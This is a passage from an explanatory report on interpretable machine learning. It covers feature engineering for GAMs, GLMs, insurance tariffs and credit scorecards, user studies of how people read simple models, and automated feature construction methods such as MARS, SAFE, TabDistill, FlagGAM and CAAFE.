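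The four-hour inspection, by contrast, applied only to the white-box model, since boosted trees have no separate terms to check. Gradient boosting had access to the same clotting features and may have relied on them, but nobody could check this term by term.

The inspection's effect on accuracy is less clear. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 when the team removed the 18 terms, but the model with 80 curves and no pair terms had already reached 0.681. The whole gain could therefore have come from removing the pair terms. Deleting another 13 curves left the AUC almost unchanged and lowered the precision–recall area from 0.130 to 0.119. The EBM with all 1,423 curves had the highest precision–recall area of any model, so shortening the model may have somewhat reduced its accuracy on the team's main measure.

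Even with the physicians' expertise, some terms were hard to judge. Most looked at least slightly problematic, and the team expected that other experts would have set a different threshold for what counted as a problem. They noticed that they sometimes made up explanations for a curve without clear evidence, and that they tended to trust the software when a curve was hard to interpret. They suggested that clinicians could choose meaningful features at the start of the project, which would shift some of the expert work from the end.

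### How actuaries build an insurance tariff

Insurers have used GLMs for decades and have well-established ways of preparing data for them. They usually fit one model for how often a customer claims and another for the average size of a claim, then multiply the two predictions to get the expected cost. Before fitting either model, they have to match policy records with claims records, which different departments often keep. They also have to calculate how much of the year each policy covers, so a policy that starts on 1 October counts as a quarter of a year's exposure in that calendar year. The Casualty Actuarial Society warns that preparing data usually takes more time than any other part of the process, and that modellers tend to underestimate how long it will take.

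Actuaries often divide every feature into categories, so that the whole tariff fits into tables of surcharges and discounts. They can choose the categories from experience. Henckaerts and colleagues use a procedure that takes them from the data:

1. Fit a GAM with smooth curves for features such as the driver's age, a smooth map for location and some interactions.
2. Fit a small decision tree to each curve. The tree's cut-offs divide the feature into bins within which the curve is nearly flat.
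3. Group postcode areas that have similar values on the map, even if they are not neighbours.
4. Fit a GLM to the resulting categories.

*Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data* (2022) uses a similar procedure for workers' compensation insurance, so that the insurer can explain the tariff to everyone concerned.

Henckaerts and colleagues tested their GLMs on 1997 data covering 163,212 Belgian motor policyholders and eleven risk factors. They compared them with single trees, random forests and boosted trees, none of which needed the bins. They used each sixth of the data in turn as test data. For the number of claims, boosted trees consistently had the lowest deviance. The GLM and the GAM came next and were nearly equal, so binning the curves had reduced accuracy only slightly. Random forests did worse, and single trees did worst. For the size of claims, no method was clearly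 better than the others.

A well-prepared GLM therefore outperformed one kind of black box but did worse than another that needed less preparation. Henckaerts and colleagues say that selecting variables and building a GLM is often "time consuming and tedious", and they see an advantage in tree-based methods because the analyst's early choices matter less.

They also estimated what the better predictions might be worth. Suppose an insurer that uses the GLM calculates a second premium for each customer with boosted trees, and keeps only customers whose ratio of new premium to old is below some threshold. Averaged over all possible thresholds, its profit would be about 3.3%. This assumes that the insurer can freely drop customers, so it is not a forecast. By the same calculation, an insurer that starts with boosted trees and uses the GLM to select customers would make about 2%, so each model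 evidently priced some customers more accurately than the other did.

For most people the two tariffs were similar. The median yearly premium was 155 euros with boosted trees and 156 with the GLM, and for half of customers the two premiums differed by no more than 12%. The difference was larger for some groups, such as customers aged around 75, who would have paid about 30% less on average with boosted trees because the predicted risk for older drivers began to rise at a later age than in the GLM.

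The tree-based methods also required expertise. Henckaerts and colleagues had to extend existing software so that random forests could handle the skewed distribution of claim sizes. A single decision tree also predicted lower risks for some customers when their claims history was worse, which an actuary would have to correct before using the tariff.

A later study, *Modelling Motor Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity Using Gradient Boosting* (Clemente, Guerreiro and Bravo, 2023), had a similar result on a much larger dataset of about 800,000 motor policies with 36 features. Boosting predicted the number of claims better, and the GLM predicted the size of claims better. The researchers cleaned the data, dealt with outliers, and selected and constructed features, so using boosting didn't remove the need for this work. Some actuaries use the two methods together. *Boosting insights in insurance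 tariff plans with machine learning methods* (Antonio, 2020) proposes fitting a boosted model first and using it to decide which features a GLM should have.

### Weight of evidence in credit scorecards

Lenders have their own standard way of preparing features for logistic regression. They divide each feature into bins and replace each bin with a number called its weight of evidence. SAS's *The HPBIN Procedure*, a software manual, gives the formula, which for a lender becomes

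$$\text{WOE} = \ln \frac{\text{share of all good customers who are in the bin}}{\text{share of all bad customers who are in the bin}}$$

Good customers are those who repay. An example from the software company MathWorks divides 1,200 customers by housing status:

| Housing status | Good | Bad | Odds of being good | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home owner | 365 | 177 | 2.06 | 0.019 |
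| Tenant | 307 | 167 | 1.84 | −0.096 |
| Other | 131 | 53 | 2.47 | 0.200 |
| All | 803 | 397 | 2.02 | |

Tenants make up 307 of the 803 good customers (38.2%) and 167 of the 397 bad ones (42.1%). The ratio of these shares is 0.909, and its logarithm is −0.096. This equals the log-odds of being a good customer among tenants, ln 1.84, minus the log-odds among all customers, ln 2.02. A negative value therefore means the bin is riskier than average.

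Because the numbers are already on the log-odds scale, housing status would have a coefficient of exactly 1 in a logistic regression with no other features. Adding features usually changes the coefficient, since tenants may also be younger or have lower incomes. The method can represent curved effects and needs only one coefficient per feature, regardless of the number of bins. But it fixes the relative positions of the bins before the analyst fits the full model. If the difference between tenants and home owners is mostly due to age, the coefficient can shrink all the housing effects together but cannot correct that one difference. A GAM instead estimates each curve while adjusting for the other features.

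Choosing the bins still takes judgement. The standard error of the tenants' value is about 0.07, so the 95% interval, from −0.24 to 0.05, includes zero. An analyst could reasonably merge tenants with home owners. Bins that are too wide hide real differences, while narrow ones can produce unstable values, and the formula is undefined for a bin with no bad customers. Missing values can have their own bin, so the analyst doesn't have to guess them.

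Analysts often compute an information value to decide which features to keep. For each bin, they subtract the share of bad customers from the share of good ones and multiply by the weight of evidence, then add up the results. For housing status the total is about 0.01, close to the minimum of zero, so this feature would contribute little to a scorecard.

The documentation of *Rprofet*, a credit-scoring package for R, describes the whole process. The analyst bins the variables, calculates their weights of evidence and information values, selects variables, plots them and adjusts the bins if necessary. The analyst may then select variables again before fitting the final logistic regression. Software does all the arithmetic, but the analyst has to look at the plots and decide whether each bin makes sense.

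### Does the effort repay itself?

Rudin concedes that simple models can take significant effort to build. Experts have to decide what counts as interpretable in their field and help construct the features, and fitting the model may require difficult optimisation. She writes that using a black box is much easier if the data are complete, clean and free of confounding. She adds that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. In 2018 she partly blamed education, because researchers were learning deep learning but not interpretable methods, which machine-learning toolkits also did little to support.

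She replies that when decisions are important, analysts' time costs less than a flawed or needlessly complicated model. Her main evidence is the New York manhole project, in which correcting errors in the data improved predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

This is a good reason to spend time on the data, but a weaker one for spending it on a white box, because corrected data would improve a black box too. The argument depends on whether the team would have found the errors without a readable model. The Münster inspection gives Rudin some support, since the physicians first raised the problem with the clotting test while going through the curves. But one of her own examples weakens the argument. Researchers found that a neural network for X-rays relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and referred to the type of machine. Rudin says an interpretable model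 would have exposed this, but so would a black box with a post-hoc explanation.

The extra effort a white-box model takes is also hard to estimate, because researchers rarely record analysts' time. The Münster team is an exception, with three people working for four hours, or twelve person-hours in total. That excludes building the 1,423 features, which probably took far longer. At the same pace, the American hospital-readmission model, with 4,456 terms, would take three people about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks. Most other accounts offer only descriptions, such as the "months" one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent adjusting a scoring system by hand.

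Black boxes also take time to build. In one comparison on French motor insurance data, automatic tuning of XGBoost ran for one to two days. The actuaries then had to choose the settings by hand, because the version with the best error scores predicted costs close to zero for nearly everyone. To measure the extra time a white box takes, researchers would have to time similar teams building both kinds of model from the same raw data. None of these projects did so, so Rudin's claim about the value of the effort remains plausible but largely untested.

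## Does a simple model form guarantee that people understand the model?

A simple model form does not guarantee that people understand the model. Its features may mean nothing to the reader, and in tests even AI researchers and data scientists have misread small logistic models and GAM plots. A white-box form lets people read the model correctly, but they also need features they recognise, a clear display and some knowledge of the data.

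### Lipton's argument about engineered features

Feature engineering can itself make a model harder to read. Lipton used this point against the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. His argument has five steps:

1. A linear model often needs heavily hand-engineered features to predict as well as a deep network.
2. Such features can lack a plain meaning.
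3. A model is decomposable only if each of its inputs, among other parts, has a meaning that someone can put into words.
4. A linear model that matches a deep network may therefore no longer be decomposable.
5. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed features, so their inputs keep their meaning.

As an example, he reports a 2016 study he did with two colleagues on clinical time series, which are repeated measurements of the same patients. Linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks only if they were no longer decomposable.

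The claim about accuracy still holds for many tabular datasets, since linear models perform poorly on benchmarks when they are given raw columns. It applies less to GAMs and decision trees.

The claim about meaning holds less generally. Many of the features that the intensive-care team in Münster constructed, such as medians and trends, are easy for any doctor to understand, and the EBM built on the team's features still beat a recurrent network.

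Lipton also overstates the case for deep networks when he describes the choice between them and linear models as a trade-off between decomposability and a transparent fitting procedure. By his own definition, a decomposable model needs meaningful parameters and calculations as well as meaningful inputs, and a deep network has huge numbers of parameters that nobody can put into words. Readable inputs make post-hoc explanations easier to follow, but the network is still a black box. At most, the linear model loses its advantage on decomposability, which is only one notion of transparency.

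### A ratio and a principal component

How much meaning a model loses depends on the feature. Compare "debt divided by income" with "third principal component of 40 lab values".

Principal component analysis replaces many correlated columns with a few weighted sums. The first sum captures as much of the variation in the columns as possible, and each later sum captures as much as possible of what is left. The third component is

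$$c_3 = a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + \dots + a_{40} z_{40}$$

where $z_k$ is the $k$th lab value on a common scale. The software chooses the weights $a_k$ from the lab values alone, so nothing ensures that the sum corresponds to a disease or any other idea a doctor has.

The debt-to-income ratio is mathematically the more complicated of the two, because debt and income interact. An extra 1,000 euros of debt raises the ratio by two percentage points for someone who earns 50,000 euros, but by only one point for someone who earns 100,000. People can still read its coefficient easily, because lenders and borrowers already think in terms of this ratio.

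The component is a plain weighted sum, but a doctor can learn almost nothing from a coefficient of 0.5 on it. In a linear model, the analyst can convert that coefficient into a weight for each lab value. If potassium has a weight of 0.3 in the component, one more unit of potassium on the common scale adds $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ to the model's sum. If the model uses several components, the analyst adds up the products for each lab value. The result is an ordinary linear model with 40 meaningful weights, which is decomposable again but much too long to work through by hand.

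This doesn't work if the analyst fits a GAM to the component. The GAM would have one curve for $c_3$, but the effect of potassium would depend on the patient's position on that curve, and therefore on the other 39 lab values. The plot would look as readable as any other GAM plot, but it wouldn't show this interaction among the 40 measurements.

### How far Räz's reply reaches

Räz accepts that engineered features may make a model less interpretable. He argues that this problem, like the fragility of linear weights, concerns using a model to understand the world. He says people still need a clear account of what it means to understand the fitted function itself.

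The reply holds if the model takes the engineered feature as its input. A reader can then know exactly how the prediction changes with $c_3$ without knowing what $c_3$ has to do with illness. But the hospital's software starts from patients' lab values and has to compute $c_3$ before it can predict anything. If the model includes that step, someone who can't say how potassium affects the prediction doesn't fully understand the model, however much they know about medicine.

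Räz's own criteria support the same conclusion. He draws on two philosophical accounts of what it takes to grasp a model. One requires being able to work out what would happen if something were different, and the other requires being able to anticipate the model's behaviour qualitatively without calculating. A doctor who sees only the coefficient on $c_3$ can do neither for a change in potassium. A patient, too, can challenge a prediction only by citing facts they recognise. Räz's reply therefore answers the complaint about fragile weights better than the complaint about unreadable inputs.

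### What makes a feature interpretable

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) go further than Lipton in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, arguing that models are only as interpretable as their features. They base this on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, health care and satellite monitoring, where they worked with experts who had no training in machine learning.

In the child-welfare project, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a lasso regression with more than 400 features. People had made all the features by hand and labelled them in English, yet most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the type of model or explanation. One label read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another feature lowered the predicted risk when both parents' dates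 of birth were missing, and an expert could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that "interpretable" is too vague to describe features and split it into separate properties. The table shows how the main ones apply to the two examples.

| Property | Requirement | Debt divided by income | Third component of 40 lab values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | the name uses words or codes that users know | yes | no, unless a note lists its ingredients |
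| Understandable | it refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | yes | no |
| Meaningful | users have reason to think it is related to the outcome | yes | no |
| Trackable | users can link it to the raw data it came from | yes | only if the analyst documents it |
| Simulatable | users could recompute it from the raw data | yes | only with all 40 weights |
| Predictive | it correlates with the outcome | probably | possibly |
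| Model-ready | it is in the form that the model works best with | perhaps after rescaling | yes |

Their list also includes "human-worded" features, which use the phrasing most natural to users, and "abstract concepts", which experts build from several data columns. One such concept is a student's participation in an online course, calculated from hours of video watched and homework attempted.

These properties can conflict. Rescaling a column or splitting a category into yes-or-no columns can help the model but make the feature harder to read. Zytek and colleagues therefore recommend reversing such steps before showing the model to its users. The social workers, for instance, preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE". Doctors in the health-care project found an average heart rate more useful when it was shown next to the original recording.

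Different readers also need features with different properties. A developer debugging the model has to see the features exactly as the model receives them, whereas a social worker needs them in the terms they use at work.

The evidence comes mostly from observation and interviews. Zytek and colleagues didn't compare how well similar users understood the same model with readable and unreadable features, so they can't say how much the features alone affect understanding. Their review of 106 papers suggests that few others have tried to measure this. Only 30 papers offered a definition or measure of an interpretable feature, and only one measured interpretability by testing users.

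### Can experts read a logistic model?

Even when the features are clear, a reader may misjudge what a coefficient does. In a logistic model, a coefficient has a constant effect on the log-odds but not on the probability. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether this confuses people and proposed a way to avoid it.

Their linearised additive model replaces the S-shaped curve that turns the sum $f(x)$ into a probability with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1:

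$$\hat{y}(x) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f(x)}{2\alpha}\right)\right), \qquad \alpha \approx 2.6$$

This function has the smallest squared distance from the S-curve of any function made of three straight pieces. The analyst doesn't need to retrain the model, only to divide the existing coefficients by 5.2. The lender's coefficient of 0.7 on late payments becomes 0.135, so one more late payment adds 13.5 percentage points to any applicant's risk until the total reaches 100%.

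Dervovic and colleagues ran the study at JPMorgan, the bank where they work. They sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners and analysed the answers of 36. Participants saw three worked scenarios and then answered six. Each scenario showed the coefficients of a two-feature logistic model and its linearised version, along with an input and both outputs. One feature then changed, and participants had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by how much.

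Participants answered slightly more questions about direction correctly with the linearised models than with the logistic models, with a 95% interval for the difference of 3 to 16 percentage points. For questions about size, the difference was between 23 and 50 points. With the logistic models, the most common answer about size was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Participants didn't always notice how much better they had done with the linearised models. Most found neither type easy to use, and only one preferred the logistic model.

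The test was harder than reading a labelled logistic regression, because participants weren't told what kind of models they were looking at, so even those who knew the logistic formula couldn't know that it applied. The result shows that experts can't reliably guess the effect of logistic coefficients from a few examples, which matters when an organisation publishes weights without explanation. They might still succeed with the formula or a conversion table in front of them.

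The linearised model also has a serious drawback for lenders. It assigns a risk of exactly zero to everyone whose logistic risk is below about 7%, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk. On data from the company Lending Club, some linearised models gave about 80% of cases a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Even so, the average loss of AUC across the credit and bankruptcy datasets was only 0.003 or less. A lender could avoid the loss of detail by keeping the logistic model and having software display each change as a probability.

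### Do visible coefficients help people use a model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided the problem of log-odds by using linear regression. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only the inputs and the prediction. For the ordinary apartments, every version gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

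The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, worse even than those who saw none. Size therefore mattered even in linear models much smaller than those researchers usually consider unreadable.

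Understanding the model better didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. But participants shown the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those shown the eight-feature black box.

The last two apartments tested whether participants would correct the model's mistakes. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

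In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the harmful effect of transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the many numbers on display had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, and that guessing the model's prediction first had anchored them to a high figure. In the fourth experiment, they dropped the guessing step and showed half of the 800 participants a warning about the unusual layout. Without the warning, visible coefficients again made people correct the model less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation according to the reported test statistics. With the warning, the difference was not significant.

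The effect appeared in three large randomised experiments, which is strong evidence that transparency can distract laypeople. It is weaker evidence about professionals who work with one model for months. The coefficients hindered participants who were busy estimating prices, but they helped the researchers find faults to use as traps. The researchers saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they looked for apartments where this would matter.

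### Data scientists and GAM plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, whose job includes looking for faults. They planted common problems in American census data on income and watched eleven participants from a large technology company examine a model trained on it. Six used a GAM from InterpretML, and the other five used SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values, to examine boosted trees. Everyone received a written tutorial on their tool.

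| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit a current model | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| For a tenth of the high earners, the average age of 38 replaced the real age | 4 |
| The data included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Someone had cut working hours into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
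| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

The false ages produced a large spike at 38 in the plot of age against income. One GAM user noticed it, couldn't explain it and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, with about half using each tool. When asked what the score axis meant on a plot of a single feature, 1.9% gave an accurate answer and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% more or less repeated the axis title, and nearly half were wrong, often because they mistook the score for the model's prediction. Even so, about two thirds rated the model as fairly ready for use.

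For some participants, the researchers scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but just as willing to deploy it.

The survey also found that GAM users answered more factual questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, and reported less mental effort. Among participants shown scrambled names, GAM users were also more sceptical of the model. So the white-box GAM's plots were easier to read than SHAP's post-hoc explanations, although few people in either group could explain the scale.

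Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between confidence and performance in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, a study of 108 people with at least two years of management experience. After an interactive tutorial, participants looked at EBM plots of demand for rental bikes and wrote down five insights for a manager. They rated the models as very useful, but their insights scored only about 1.9 out of 6 on average. Some identified a commuter pattern from peaks in the morning and evening, while others wrote only that rentals were "busiest on Friday and Saturday". The average was low partly because the scoring rewarded insights that combined several variables and gave few points for a correct reading of one curve.

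Half of the participants received an EBM chosen from 92 similarly accurate versions to match their earlier ratings. Their preferences differed so much that 53 people received 44 different versions, but their insights were no better than those of people who received a version at random.

Interaction terms are harder to read than single curves, as the physicians in Münster found with their heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing heat maps with several curves for the same feature, each applying under a stated condition. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off, whereas the comparison GA2M needs one curve and seven heat maps to show the hour's effect. In a test, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from the conditional curves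 than from the heat maps.

### Weights or rules

Researchers have also compared linear weights with decision trees, with mixed results. In the largest recent test, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted a neural network's output with the help of a small linear model, a small tree or both. Each dataset had six features. The linear model's weights helped most with wine quality, where the relations were roughly linear, and the tree's rules helped most with identifying poisonous mushrooms, where the relations were nonlinear.

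Participants predicted less accurately when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it. They also did worse when asked to change one feature so that the outcome would change, as a refused applicant might do when deciding what to do next. The comparison between weights and rules may partly reflect how well each simple model imitated the network, since someone could read a poor imitation perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

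The reader's profession also affects which form they prefer. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed people four very short models for loans and online fraud: a one-term equation and three simplified rules. For each model, 92% to 100% of answers about the direction of a feature's effect were correct. In 57% of cases, finance and risk specialists chose a rule that gave only directions, while AI researchers chose rules with points in 72% of theirs.

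### What a reader has to learn

How much training readers need depends on what they want to do with the model. They need very little to tell whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction in a short model, since nearly everyone gets this right.

To judge the size of an effect, people have to know the model's scale and how to convert it. The tutorial in the survey of data scientists covered this, yet hardly anyone could explain the score axis afterwards, so a few written pages are probably not enough. Showing effects as probabilities would remove much of the need for conversion, but people would still have to learn that the effect varies with the starting risk.

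Finding mistakes takes the most expertise, because a reader has to know the subject well enough to doubt a spike at age 38 and the data well enough to guess where it came from. In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This is only a correlation, and some experienced participants still saw nothing wrong.

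A set procedure may help as much as experience. The Münster physicians worked from an agreed list of concerns, and in the apartment experiments a short warning removed the harm caused by showing people the coefficients. An organisation could give reviewers a checklist and have software flag unusual cases.

None of these studies randomly assigned readers to either thorough training or none. They show that a short tutorial often fails, but not how many hours of training would be enough.

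## Can software do the feature engineering?

Software can do much of the feature engineering. Programs can choose cut-off points, curves and interactions from the data, and language models can also propose features based on knowledge of the subject. The finished model can still be a white box, because it doesn't have to include the program that constructed its features. But a person still has to judge whether a feature will be available when the model is in use, whether it reflects a quirk of the records, and whether its use is acceptable.

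### Choosing columns, knots and products

Stepwise selection, one of the oldest methods, adds or removes existing columns one at a time. Like the lasso, it can remove features from a model but can't change the shape of a feature's effect.

MARS, which the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991, can also choose shapes and interactions. The method builds a linear model out of hinge functions:

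1. Start with an intercept.
2. Try every feature $x$ and every possible knot $t$. For each combination, add the two hinges $\max(0, x-t)$ and $\max(0, t-x)$, and keep the pair that reduces the squared error most.
3. Repeat this step, but also try multiplying each new pair by a term already in the model. The products are interactions.
4. When the model reaches a set size, delete terms one at a time, starting with those that matter least. Keep the version with the best fit after a penalty for size.

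With ten features and 100 possible knots for each, the first round compares 1,000 pairs of hinges. If no product may use the same feature twice, the second round compares 2,800. The search replaces the slow work of placing knots by eye, and the reader can still check every knot and slope. Products of hinges are harder to read. For example, $\max(0, \text{debt}-40) \times \max(0, \text{late payments}-1)$ affects only borrowers above both thresholds, and its effect grows with both features. Because the search is greedy, it can miss an exclusive-or pattern, as CART can.

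### Borrowing cut-offs from a black box

Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, proposed using a black box to find features for a white-box model. Their method, surrogate-assisted feature extraction (SAFE), has four steps:

1. Fit a black box, such as boosted trees, to the raw columns.
2. Measure how its predictions respond to each feature. For a numerical feature, set it to the same value $v$ in all $n$ training rows, leave the other features as they are, and average the predictions: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(v, x_{i,\text{others}})$. Repeat this for many values of $v$.
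3. Cut the feature wherever this average changes markedly. For a categorical feature, merge the categories that have similar average predictions.
4. Turn each bin or group into a yes-or-no feature, fit a linear or logistic regression to these features, and discard the black box.

They first tried SAFE on 500 artificial cases. The outcome depended on a numerical feature, whose effect jumped at −3 and 2.5, and on a category whose 40 levels really formed three groups. SAFE recovered both patterns almost exactly. Plain logistic regression was right 73.6% of the time, boosted trees 96.0% and logistic regression with SAFE's features 97.6%.

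In a small benchmark, the new features improved 22 of 24 results for logistic regression and classification trees. But Gosiewska and colleagues used the test data to decide how finely to cut the features, which favours the method. In *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (2020), Gosiewska and Biecek ran a larger test on 30 datasets from the public collection OpenML, with a fixed rule for the cuts. With tuned boosted trees as the black box, SAFE raised the AUC of logistic regression on nine datasets, left it unchanged on six and lowered it on 15.

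The gains were largest where plain logistic regression did poorly. On electricity price data, the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86, although the boosted trees reached 0.92. On the tic-tac-toe data, plain logistic regression was already perfect, and SAFE reduced its AUC to 0.74. Splitting a column into a few bins discards information, and merging categories can remove distinctions that matter.

Each boosted tree in this benchmark had only one split, so the black boxes were additive models. An EBM would have fitted such curves directly, without reducing them to a few steps. SAFE instead produces a short table of coefficients. In one model of credit risk, it cut the loan's duration at 12 and 30 months. Compared with loans below the first cut, those between the cuts added 0.58 to the log-odds of bad credit, and longer ones added 1.11. A lender can easily judge whether those cuts make sense. On one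 split of the data, the model had 25 coefficients instead of 49, and its AUC was 0.79 instead of 0.78. Averaged over ten such splits, however, SAFE lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.77.

### Asking a foundation model which features interact

EBMs already choose pairs of features automatically, with the FAST procedure. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a tabular foundation model, TabPFN, to choose them. Its method, TabDistill, first gives TabPFN the training data. For each row, a second program then hides different combinations of features and records how the prediction changes, to find the features that affect it jointly. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which makes its predictions without TabPFN.

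They tested it on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, where lower is better.

| Interactions in the model | Regression error, TabDistill | Regression error, FAST | AUC, TabDistill | AUC, FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 4.79 | 3.25 | 4.66 |
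| 5 | 3.27 | 5.00 | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill did best when the model could include only a few interactions, which is also when the model is easiest to read. In classification, its lead in AUC was gone once the model included five interactions. The ranks probably exaggerate the differences because seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, so FAST would drop seven places if all seven did even slightly better.

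In a case study on the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill's average error was less than 1% lower than FAST's (536 against 540) when each model had ten interactions. TabDistill's model was harder to read because five of its ten terms combined three or more features. One combined the car's model, its age and the seller's latitude and longitude. FAST chose only pairs, which can be drawn as heat maps.

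TabDistill's choices were more stable than FAST's, at least on the regression datasets from TabArena. When Jia and colleagues reduced the sample used for choosing interactions from 500 rows to 400, TabDistill kept 75% of its interactions and FAST kept 60%. But they warn that TabDistill can pass on false interactions from the foundation model and is slow on large datasets. A reader can inspect each chosen term in the EBM, but can't see why TabPFN's predictions led to its selection.

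### Thresholds as features

Doctors and lenders often think in thresholds, such as "risk is higher when this value exceeds 6". *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) builds an additive model from such statements. For a yes-or-no outcome, the program tries thresholds at regular intervals in the lower and upper parts of each numerical feature's range. It tests whether the cases beyond each threshold have an unusual outcome rate, and adjusts for the number of tests. It keeps at most one low and one high threshold per feature as flags, adds flags for unusual categories, and fits a logistic regression to all the flags.

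For patients with a chronic liver disease, one flag was a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the 62 patients at or above this level, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients. The upper limit of the normal range is 1.2, so the flag is the same for a patient at 5.9 as for one at 1.0. Zhao and Welsch warn against using such cut-offs for diagnosis.

On six classification datasets, the flags closed between half and three quarters of the AUC gap between plain logistic regression and an EBM without pair terms. On German credit data, for instance, the AUCs were 0.758 for logistic regression, 0.775 for FlagGAM, 0.792 for the EBM and 0.815 for XGBoost. On California house prices, $R^2$ was 0.59 for a linear model, 0.74 with the flags and 0.77 for the EBM.

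Flags work well with missing data because a missing value triggers no flag. When Zhao and Welsch deleted half of the test entries at random, FlagGAM's AUC fell by 0.039 on average and the EBM's by 0.052. The EBM's AUC had been higher before the deletion, so the two ended up about equal. In practice, values are often missing for a reason, such as a doctor seeing no need for a test. If missingness predicts the outcome, the program can add a flag for it, but someone who knows the records has to work out what that flag means.

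### Features proposed by language models

None of these methods uses the meaning of a column. To a program that sees only numbers, debt and income are as good a pair to divide as debt and postcode. Language models can use column names and descriptions, and Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, built the first influential system to do this, called CAAFE. It works in a loop:

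1. The user describes the dataset. The program adds the column names, data types, shares of missing values and ten sample rows.
2. A language model writes a short piece of Python code for one or more new features, with a comment on why each should help.
3. The program runs the code and fits a classifier with and without the new features on ten random splits of the training data.
4. It keeps the features if they improve accuracy and AUC on average, reports the result to the language model and asks for more. The loop runs ten times.

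Hollmann and colleagues tested the features on 14 small datasets with five kinds of final model. They also tried Deep Feature Synthesis, an older program, which in these tests only added and multiplied numerical columns. Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon choose and combine several kinds of model automatically.

| Final model | AUC, original columns | AUC, with sums and products | AUC, with CAAFE (GPT-4) |
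|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| Random forest | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.803 |
| Auto-sklearn 2 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.818 |
| AutoGluon | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.812 |
| TabPFN | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.822 |

The sums and products helped logistic regression but hardly changed the average results of the black boxes, or made them worse. We might expect a linear model to gain most, since it can't construct features by itself. But CAAFE's features helped logistic regression about as much as they helped random forests and TabPFN, so they didn't narrow the gap. That comparison was slightly unfair to logistic regression, because CAAFE kept the features that improved TabPFN's predictions.

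The averages also depend heavily on one dataset, tic-tac-toe. Without it, the average gain for TabPFN falls from 0.024 to about 0.006. The dataset's description states the rule for winning, so the language model only had to turn that rule into code.

Some of the gain may come from memory, because the language models had probably read about the older public datasets during training. Hollmann and colleagues therefore included four datasets published after the models' training data ended, and the average gain on those was 0.004. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (Küken, Purucker and Hutter, 2024) tested for memorisation, for instance by asking models to complete rows. It excluded eight of its 35 datasets because they showed signs of memorisation with at least one of four language models.

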